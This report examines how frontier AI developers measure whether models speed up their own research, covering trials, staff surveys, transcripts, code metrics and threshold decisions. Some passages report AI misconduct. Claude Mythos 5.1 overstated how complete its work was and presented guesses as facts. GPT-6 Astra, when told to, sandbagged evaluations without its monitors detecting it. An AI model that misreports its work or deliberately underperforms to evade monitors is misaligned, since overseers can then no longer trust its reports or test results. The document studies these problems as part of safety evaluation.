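Researchers also need time to learn what a new model can do. In Righetti's trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them troubleshoot. Frontier researchers are experienced users and should learn faster, but in the first week they may still give a new model only the kinds of work that suited the old one. A trial run that week would probably understate the eventual uplift.

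Shared code spreads the benefit of the model to people who do not have it. Suppose researchers with the new model work twice as fast as before, partly because they have used it to improve the company's shared tools. If those tools also make the control group 1.3 times as fast, the trial shows an uplift of 2/1.3, or about 1.5x, instead of 2x. Shared chips can make the uplift look too large, because the control group has to wait longer if the group with the model fills the queue with experiments.

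Secrecy makes the result hard to check, because an outside evaluator would need access to an unreleased model and confidential projects. The company could use its own staff as graders, but they might not want to find an uplift that triggers costly safeguards. It would help if the graders did not know which work involved the new model, though the participants would always know. Some results might also stay private. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the researchers who ran them, and the researchers did not expect to publish three, for commercial or security reasons.

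A developer has an advantage over outside researchers because it can keep one version of the model fixed until its trial ends. Outside researchers sometimes find that a company has changed the model in the middle of their study.

### Designs that could work

The obstacles affect some designs more than others:

| Design | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising tasks | Uplift on separate tasks, with relatively few people | Long projects, and tasks that researchers hold back |
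| Staggering access by team | Effect on a team's ordinary work, including reviews and waiting | Small effects, and benefits that spread between teams |
| Comparing the new model with the previous one | What the new model adds | The total uplift from AI |
| Short sprints on held-out problems | Speed and quality on the same problems | Choice of problems, large training runs and gains from practice |
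| Using outside experts as stand-ins | Uplift for researchers who can still work without AI | The company's code, chips and specialised skills |

Randomising tasks removes lasting differences between people from the comparison, and these account for a fifth of the variation if the correlation is 0.2. Detecting a 1.5x speedup then takes about 77 tasks per arm instead of 96. At ten tasks each, the trial needs 16 people in total, compared with 54 if the developer randomises people. However, this works only if the tasks are separate. If a researcher uses AI to build a tool on Monday and uses that tool in a task without AI on Tuesday, the second task also benefits from AI.

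Staggered access interferes least with normal work, because companies often introduce a new model gradually anyway. OpenAI, for example, initially restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. A developer could choose at random which teams get a model first. It should not start with the most enthusiastic teams, because they might have sped up more than the others even without it.

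The number of teams limits what this design can show. With eight teams, there are 70 ways to choose the four that go first. If the model has no effect, there is still a 2 in 70 chance, or about 3%, that every early team improves more than every late team or that every early team improves less. With six teams the chance is 2 in 20, or 10%, so this comparison alone could never reach 5% significance. The developer would also have to keep the late teams waiting long enough for a difference to appear.

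*Cyborg evals* proposes comparing the new model with the previous one, which avoids the problem of researchers refusing to work without AI. But the gain from one model to the next may be small, and detecting a 1.2x gain takes about 472 tasks per arm. To estimate the total uplift as well, the developer could add a small group without AI, as Anthropic's virology trial did. If AI triples output, detecting its effect takes only about 13 tasks per arm, so a few volunteers might be enough. They would give only a rough estimate, and they might be out of practice at working without AI.

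Sprints are probably the most practical option before release. The developer could give its researchers problems that colleagues have solved but not published, as long as they have not seen the solutions. If each researcher did four half-day problems, two with the new model and two without AI, a two-day trial with about 39 people could detect a 1.5x uplift. Giving everyone the same problems should make task times vary less, which would reduce the number of people needed.

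*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at several points in a procedure instead of testing once whether uplift occurred. In an AI research sprint, the developer could record when each person has working code, a valid result and a correct interpretation. If AI gets people to working code four times as fast but to a correct interpretation only 1.2 times as fast, much of the time saved early on is lost to checking or mistakes.

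Outside experts can take part in longer trials, because their absence from normal work does not delay the developer's own projects. In a trial at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funded by Anthropic and the Gates Foundation, Lyttelton and Wilmers offer half of the participating social scientists Claude Code for two months and survey everyone again after three and six months. Many of the 1,260 researchers in the first survey can still provide a comparison without agents, because only 20% of them used coding agents more than once a week, according to Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). The trial's results were not out when Anthropic described the survey in May.

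The MIT trial covers a more realistic length of time than a sprint, but its participants are social scientists, who do not train large models or work in a company's shared codebase. University researchers in machine learning would be more like a developer's own staff. The developer would still have to guess whether its staff gain more from AI than those researchers, because they are better at using it, or less, because they are already fast.

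Government institutes have also run trials, though not with AI researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial concerned attackers with less than expert skill, so it didn't need to recruit experts, who are the hardest participants to find. UK AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot that tested common workplace tasks with a sample meant to represent the British workforce. These projects show that a government institute can organise controlled trials, but a trial of frontier researchers would also need the companies' cooperation.

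Chan and colleagues have proposed trials of AI research itself, and rate their feasibility as moderate. They suggest deciding in advance how people and AI will work together, such as whether a person may redirect the AI or take over part of the task. They also want developers to compare AI's effect on safety research with its effect on capabilities research. If AI doubled the speed of capabilities work but made safety work only 1.2 times as fast, an average across the company would hide the difference. However, detecting the smaller speedup takes 472 tasks per arm.

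### Whether the results come too late

Trials are valuable mainly because the evidence that is easier to collect is ambiguous. Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic's 4x survey figure could mean several things, and called for better estimates of uplift at AI companies. Records of output are also ambiguous. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company's supply of chips had also grown substantially, which makes it hard to say how much the agents contributed. A trial can avoid this problem by giving the same number of chips to researchers with and without the agents.

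The case against trials is that the result may describe an obsolete model. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in METR's first trial warned that it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later. Month-long projects make a trial more realistic but also especially vulnerable to this problem, because the developer has time to replace the model before the trial ends.

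Righetti proposes running thorough trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is relatively cheap. Righetti accepts that the plan works only if a company can reverse its decisions, for example by tightening a released model's safeguards after a worrying result.

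That condition is harder to meet in AI research. A company can take a model away from its researchers, but it cannot easily undo what they have learned or the next model they have trained with the first model's help. If AI doubles the pace of research, six months between trials will bring a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace. A developer would therefore need to test more often as its research sped up, while its researchers' time was also becoming more valuable.

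Public release is also too late a deadline for this risk, because research can speed up as soon as staff start using the model. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before giving staff wide access, then published its assessment about six weeks later. A two-day sprint would have delayed staff access further, but a four-week staggered introduction could have fitted into the six weeks that followed.

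If researchers who barely know the model already get a 3x speedup on unfamiliar problems in a quick trial, the developer has good reason to act without waiting for a longer study. A low result is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because researchers may still be learning to use it and the trial leaves out most of a long project. Righetti recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, and deciding in advance which results would trigger them. Otherwise a two-day trial could produce a warning months before the developer is ready to respond.

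## Estimating uplift from surveys and usage records

A developer that cannot finish a trial in time can still survey its researchers about how much a model helps them and study records of how they used it. A survey takes days, and records of code and agent sessions accumulate during normal work. METR plans to use more of both now that its trials have become harder to run. Anthropic (2025) combined them in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and studied how staff used its coding agent, Claude Code.

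Neither surveys nor usage records include a control group, so survey respondents and the people who analyse usage records both have to imagine how the work would have gone without AI.

### Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule out the automation of entry-level research. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which covered both autonomy and uplift.

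To measure autonomy, Anthropic asked 16 people whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would probably turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an "L4", its grade for entry-level researchers. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace an L4. Anthropic then contacted the other five. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

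Estimates of uplift ranged from 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x), with a mean of 152% (about 2.5x) and a median of 100% (2x). One answer can move the mean a lot in such a small group. If all 16 respondents gave an estimate and only one answered 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean to about 115%.

As with the hypothetical model Y, low autonomy did not rule out high uplift. Some respondents reported that, with some guidance, Opus 4.6 sometimes finished a task in under a day that would take an L4 a week.

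Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users and produced higher estimates of uplift. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. This was sensible because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but it means that changes in the average between surveys partly reflect who answered.

### METR's objections

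In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR found several faults in this survey. The most serious was that the lowest probability respondents could give for a model being able to replace junior researchers was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have chosen this answer whether they each put the chance at 1% or 40%, and a 40% chance would not justify calling the risk very low.

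The framing may also have influenced the answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a level of stricter safeguards), and staff read in the introduction that their answers were a main input in deciding whether that level applied. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so staff could tell which answer the company expected.

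Anthropic followed up only with the people who had given worrying answers. If one person in five would change their answer after a conversation, whatever their first answer, contacting everyone would have changed one of the five worrying answers and about two of the eleven reassuring ones, raising the number of worrying answers to about six. Contacting only the five could not raise the number. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

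One of the five never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted the missing reply as a "no". In its original review, METR treated this as a significant fault in how Anthropic presented its evidence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

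METR rated the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor problems, and the answer options and the heavy reliance on staff judgment as significant ones. Developers in its first trial had believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge what it might do with better software.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had used only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. This matters for later models because respondents to the same survey could again unanimously answer "no" about a model that had a 40% chance of replacing junior staff. Even a perfect survey about replacement would not address METR's other concern, that research could speed up greatly while people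 still direct it.

Most of these faults are easy to fix. METR recommends letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "<1% chance". It also recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how long each person had used the model.

Anthropic put a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview to 18 staff for that model's system card in April. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four others gave it even odds of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Five of 18 therefore gave a worrying answer, compared with five of 16 for Opus 4.6 before the follow-ups, even though Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model. Staff may have become stricter about what counts as a replacement. Chance could also explain the lack of an increase, since if 30% of all staff would give a worrying answer, random groups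 of 18 would include three to seven of them about 80% of the time.

### Speed, output and value

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams. They estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about 4x. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about what the question meant.

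The condition about projects excludes the extra work that people take on when AI makes it quick. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have spent that long on it.

A survey can ask about speed, output or value, and the answers may be far apart. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose the week has 40 hours and AI does not help with anything else:

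- **Speed:** the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast.
- **Output on the usual projects:** these got 36 hours instead of 40, so output fell to 0.9x.
- **Value:** if the website is worth as much as six hours of ordinary work, the week produced 42 hours' worth of value instead of 40, or 1.05x.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked them one question about speed and three about the value of their work, judged by what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. For the value questions, METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would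 still have produced without AI.

| Survey | What people estimated | Quantity | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 16 staff | Uplift from using Opus 4.6 | Productivity | 2x |
| Anthropic, 130 staff | Output with Mythos Preview and with no AI, on projects they would have had anyway | Output | About 4x |
| METR, 349 workers | Change in the time that tasks take | Speed | 3x |
| METR, same workers | Months, copies or fraction of value | Value | 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question |

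METR's respondents would be well past a 2x threshold on the speed question and at or below it on the value questions. The three value questions also produced different results. METR had designed the questions about months and fractions to give equivalent answers and was surprised by the gap. A developer that sets a threshold of "2x uplift" without specifying the survey question therefore leaves much of the decision about whether it has been crossed to whoever writes the survey.

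The value questions come closer to what a threshold is meant to detect, but they are harder to answer. METR examined seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could inspect public work by two, and it was confident that both had overstated the value. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI.

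METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have corrected for the overconfidence that METR's trials had revealed, they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favors the first explanation. If it is right, other respondents are overstating their speedup, and a developer might get lower, more accurate estimates by first telling its staff how much people have overestimated it. METR instead recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may have a more realistic view of what a team delivers.

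Asking the same people about different dates avoids comparing different samples. METR used the same wording for each date, and its median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. If respondents exaggerate by a similar amount each time, that would distort the trend less than the level. But the 2025 figure relies on respondents remembering their impressions, and people who now find AI very useful may remember the older tools as worse than they seemed at the time.

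### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Transcripts of coding sessions show what people asked for and received, so researchers don't have to rely on people's impressions. In a study for METR, Amy Deng (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. Deng divided these estimates by the time each person actually spent, which gave time savings ranging from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people.

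Deng regards these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift. People use Claude Code for tasks where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out the rest of their work. Someone who spends four hours coding at 4x and four hours in meetings at 1x has an overall uplift of 2.5x. The transcripts also include work that nobody would have done by hand. One staff member judged that 3.5 of the eight code changes in a sample were work of this kind, and those changes accounted for about 47% of the estimated time the sample would have taken without AI.

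The estimates may also be too high. Deng compared the language model's estimates with 34 human estimates. The model's were usually within a factor of two or three, but were more often too high than too low relative to the human ones. The model tended to count a session as successful when the user left without complaining. It could also fail to account for work that a later session undid.

Deng measured time spent by counting ten-minute windows in which a person had typed at least one message. A researcher who typed an instruction and then spent half an hour reading the result would therefore count as working for only ten minutes, which would make the time saving look three times as large as it was.

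Several staff also estimated their own time savings for a few days, and every estimate was lower than the figure from their transcripts. People tend to exaggerate such gains. If these staff did too, the transcript figures overstate the savings even more.

Transcripts capture work with several agents at once, which METR's trials handled badly. The person with the largest time saving ran more than two main agents on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng counted each ten-minute window once, regardless of how many agents were running, so parallel sessions did not inflate the human time. But seven people are too few to tell whether running more agents caused the larger saving or whether that person had more work suited to agents.

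Epoch AI has adapted the method to OpenAI's public repository for its coding agent, Codex. Three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each merged change without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor's merged work exceeds 24 hours on a small but growing share of days, although some of it may have been done on earlier days. Outsiders can repeat this analysis because the code is public, which is rarely true of AI companies' research.

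### Why the amount of code is not uplift

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged for production in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more because they also count scripts and experimental code.

Uplift can be almost any size when AI writes a large share of the code. An engineer who writes 100 useful lines by hand and lets an agent add 400 lines that hardly matter has an AI share of 80% and an uplift of about 1x. An engineer who hands over most of the difficult work might have the same share and an uplift of 3x. Redwood Research has argued that engineers' productivity might not double even if AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. The share also has little room left to rise before it reaches 100%, so it will barely change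 even if uplift goes from 2x to 20x.

The amount of code per person does not have that limit. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic considers 8x almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Kwa tried to work out what it implies, using a formula in which research needs both code and everything else that researchers do:

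uplift = (growth in code)^*β* × (growth in other work)^(1 − *β*)

*β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If *β* was 0.5 and other work did not grow, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

Researchers also change how they divide their time when coding becomes faster, but this changes the uplift estimate surprisingly little. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, they will spend less time coding. In one version of Kwa's calculation, coding falls from 50% of their time to 17%, so they must be producing code 23 times as fast to reach 8 times the total output, and uplift is 2.75x. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend more time coding. Coding then takes up 83% of their time, each hour of it yields only 4.8 times as much code as before, and uplift is 2.91x.

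The share of time spent on coding before AI matters much more. Kwa chose half because people asked about it tended to find that reasonable. At 30% the formula gives an uplift of 1.9x, and at 70% it gives 4.3x. A company could reduce this uncertainty by looking at how its researchers divided their time in 2024.

The calculation also assumes that a line of code does as much as it used to. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, near the middle of that range, the growth in code after adjusting for length is about 4.4x. With that adjustment, a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift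 of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

This gives a rough check on the staff poll. For Kwa's formula to produce the 4x that staff reported in March, AI would need to have doubled the output of all non-coding work, even with the second quarter's higher code figure. That seems a lot for work such as choosing experiments and talking to colleagues. The poll and the code records both point to a substantial uplift, but the records fit about 2x or 3x more easily than 4x.

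### Agent time

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek points out. The total includes agents that other agents started. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

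An agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds a full workday to the total, so 3.1 agent-workdays does not mean three extra researchers for every person, or an uplift of 4.1x. A better agent can also lower the figure. If a new model did the same work in half the time, OpenAI would record 1.55 agent-workdays instead of 3.1, although its researchers would get their results sooner.

Agent time is more useful as a record of how people work and what they delegate. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that every category grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the output. This fits the other evidence that agents mostly carry out plans people have made.

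OpenAI's record of internal technical support requests may be a closer measure of uplift than its records of code or agent time. Researchers have been posting fewer requests in one of the main support channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions because attendance fell. Those requests came from real delays in ongoing research, so solving them faster should free up time for both the researchers and the people who used to help them. However, the number of posts can't be used to calculate how much time is saved, and OpenAI's evidence that agents caused the decline is partly anecdotal.

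### Records that bear on autonomy

How often people have to step in is a more direct measure of what agents can do alone. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The success rate alone would therefore make the agents look much more independent than they were.

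OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Frequent interventions fit that definition, but they would be evidence against any claim that the system could replace a researcher.

The same interventions may reduce uplift very little. Suppose an agent completes a task that would take a researcher six hours, but needs the researcher to correct it twice. If explaining the task, making the corrections and checking the result take 20 minutes altogether, the researcher has spent an eighteenth of the usual time.

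Anthropic keeps a similar record. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A task counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A copy of Claude judges this, and it may mistake a user's silence for approval, as Deng's language model did. People also choose which tasks to give Claude, so the rate will understate its progress if they give it harder work as it improves, and overstate it if they learn to avoid its weaknesses.

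Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August also concerns autonomy. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic released the estimate alongside three measurements of the pace of AI development. Extra work led by AI can raise this share even if AI takes over nothing that people used to lead. If AI leads 10 tasks out of 100 and researchers then have it lead 22 more that they would not otherwise have done, it leads 32 out of 122, or 26%. The estimate would be more informative if Anthropic separated new kinds of work from work it was doing before agents arrived.

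Anthropic's other statements from August show how much these measures can differ. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code that the company merged into its products, and Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. AI was also leading about a quarter of the work, and none of these three figures can be calculated from the others.

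A developer could better connect measures of autonomy and uplift by recording how many minutes people spend on each task they delegate, including instructions, corrections and checks. If that time falls towards zero on tasks the company had to do anyway, autonomy is rising, and the hours saved contribute directly to uplift. Counting interventions without timing them gives a ten-second hint the same weight as an afternoon of corrections.

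## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold usually has test scores, survey answers and usage records that disagree. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model did so well on the company's automated research tasks that the results could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's capability index was rising faster than before. But staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its AI R&D threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

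The staff's experience is relevant to Anthropic's automation condition, and the index to its acceleration condition. Few people inside or outside the company thought the model could replace the whole staff, so the hard question was why the index had risen faster.

### How the capability trend works

Anthropic adapted its index from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic calculates the change in trend in five steps:

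1. It collects the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of the tests.
2. It estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, on the same scale.
3. It plots the capability of its own models against time, keeping only those that set a new record.
4. It picks a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it.
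5. It divides the later slope by the earlier one.

The second step uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. A common version is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. If *D* is 150 and *a* is 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 88%, and one at 170 would score 98%. Above that, even a large gain in capability barely changes the score, which is why easy benchmarks left Mythos Preview's position on the index uncertain.

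For Mythos Preview, the slope ratio was between 1.86x and 4.3x, depending on which of the three previous models Anthropic used as the breakpoint. Suppose the index normally rises by one point a month, and the newest model is four points above that trend. If the breakpoint is a model from two months earlier, the index has risen six points in two months, or three times the usual slope. If it is a model from six months earlier, the same four-point jump is spread over six months, so the index has risen ten points in that time, or about 1.7 times the usual slope.

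Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the bend in the trend would disappear. The bend remained, but its size changed considerably.

The slope ratio cannot distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration until more models come out. If progress in the example returned to one point a month for the next six months, the index would have risen 12 points in the eight months since the later breakpoint, and the ratio would fall from 3x to 1.5x.

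### Anthropic's reasons for a "no"

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but denied that AI had doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence was that people had made the advances behind the jump. It interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that the older models available at the time had not helped significantly. Interviews are a good way to find out who had an idea, but they are less reliable for estimating how long the work would have taken without AI, which people often misjudge. AI might also have helped indirectly by freeing researchers from other tasks.

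Anthropic also argued that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the trend could not show that Mythos Preview itself was accelerating progress. For the same reason, a steady trend is only limited reassurance. Anthropic uses the trend mainly to rule out acceleration, but a steady slope would have ruled it out only for the earlier models, without showing what Mythos Preview might contribute to building its successors.

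Anthropic's third argument was that the uplift its staff reported, about 4x, was far too small to double progress. Whether that is true depends on the elasticity, which the company did not publish.

Finally, early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions did not hold up. Staff made several such claims in the first weeks of internal use. When Anthropic looked into them, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is good evidence against a high degree of autonomy but weaker evidence against uplift, because reliably carrying out someone's plan can save them weeks of work. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed useful contributions that nobody had noticed.

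The largest factor in the overall decision was the judgment of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and on watching how research was going. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, and it published three examples of Mythos Preview's failures to give them some idea of it. In one, a user asked whether Anthropic's API would reject two user messages in a row. The model confidently gave two contradictory explanations, and it didn't run the simple test that settled the question until the user asked for it.

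| Reason for the decision | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| People made the advances behind the jump | No. Anthropic gave details to external reviewers but did not publish them |
| The trend reflects help from earlier models | Yes, from the order of events |
| 4x uplift is too small to double progress | Partly. The method is clear, but the elasticity is missing |
| Early claims of AI discoveries shrank | No. Anthropic does not describe the discoveries |
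| The model is not close to replacing senior staff | Partly, from three examples and outside tests of what the model can do alone |

Outsiders could therefore check Anthropic's conclusion that the automation threshold had not been crossed better than they could check the same conclusion about acceleration. METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before release, but testing a model does not reveal how a company made its last breakthrough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's reasoning in the February risk report more closely, but it covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

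### The August 2026 Risk Report

Four months later, in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed, as Benzinga reported. It still rated the risk from automated research as low. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic said it was less confident because its most concrete tests had saturated and it was seeing early signs of a possible acceleration.

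The report also covered a stronger internal system, Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily. The company did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer that assessed only its released models would miss such a system, even though an unreleased model can speed up research as much as a released one.

Anthropic built a test called CoBench to replace its saturated tasks, using problems its engineers had already solved. The model gets the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem. Another model compares the first model's answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

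In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which lowers that model's score in particular and may exaggerate Model 2's lead over it.

CoBench is more realistic than a task with artificial data, but the 85% mark is a judgment. Anthropic included only problems that its engineers had solved, so a single engineer given a random selection might score well below 100%. The test also covers only the diagnosis of known problems, so a model could score 90% and be unable to choose a research direction, or score 60% and save its users a lot of time.

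The public could not see most of Anthropic's evidence on acceleration, because the company redacted many of its leading indicators as sensitive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have asked for an external review of the report but did not, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. The report also covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure a very recent acceleration.

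### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic had found Claude Mythos 5 well below the level of its human engineers and in line with the expected trend, and on 1 September it reached much the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic no longer ran the old automated tasks and again relied most on its own staff's experience. The newer model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and repeated actions that were not working.

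Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the capability index, compared with 160.73 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. The confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.20 to 169.00. Mowshowitz treats a gain of 1.5 points as about a month of progress, so the interval spans roughly seven months of progress. The index can show a trend over several years, but it cannot reliably rank models with similar scores or detect a change of pace that began last month.

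Anthropic now thinks that Mythos Preview's jump was a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it permanently steeper. That fits its April explanation that a particular advance by people caused the jump, but doesn't prove it, since AI could also contribute to a one-off advance. And by October METR, using different benchmarks, estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled.

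Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on CoBench, but staff found it somewhat more useful for the same kind of work. Anthropic suggests that it scored lower because it investigated problems more briefly during the test. This may be right, but Anthropic should question reassuring scores as readily as it questions this low one.

METR had ten business days of access to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. It also studied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed one of its staff. The model did very well on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but worse than experts at open-ended research and at judging arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

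METR's findings are consistent with Anthropic's own assessment, as Anthropic says. But METR did not set out to verify whether the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold, and did not estimate uplift. It expected Mythos 5.1 to give more uplift than Mythos Preview, and suspected that the staff estimate of 4x for the earlier model was too high. It tentatively thought that the abilities it had measured were not enough for a drastic acceleration. METR's evaluation was therefore a much stronger check on the model's autonomy than on its effect on the pace of research.

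Even published scores can be hard to check. An analysis of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, hosted by the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on private test software or very large computing budgets. It also found that such practices were common across the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more about model comparisons than OpenAI or Google.

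### How OpenAI decided about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks, but put the burden of proof the other way round. After seeing test results and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and treated this doubt as a reason to take precautions. It confirmed at the launch in September that Astra had reached that level. By contrast, Anthropic's growing doubt about AI R&D lowered its stated confidence but did not change its answer.

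OpenAI's five tests of Astra for self-improvement relate to what the model can do alone, although the company's High level concerns how much a model speeds up human researchers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of the launch, and none of them concerns self-improvement.

The AI newsletter Latent Space reported at the launch that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. OpenAI's High level requires the equivalent of a mid-career research engineer, so an intern could fall short of it. But many copies of an intern-level model working all night might help a researcher more than one experienced engineer would. Calling Astra an intern therefore doesn't establish whether its impact has reached the High level.

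OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could sandbag (deliberately do badly in an evaluation) without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this unprompted, and Anthropic's monitoring found no cases of sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But a low score rules out an ability only if the model was trying, so the possibility of sandbagging weakens any conclusion that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test. Evidence from daily work is harder to fake, because a model would have to hold back over thousands of tasks.

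### The proposal to stop at two months

A critic argued in a May 2026 forum post that OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement would take effect too late. One sign of that level is a fivefold speedup that OpenAI could sustain for several months. If "several" means six, OpenAI would make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress before it could confirm the speedup. The critic estimated roughly three years' worth.

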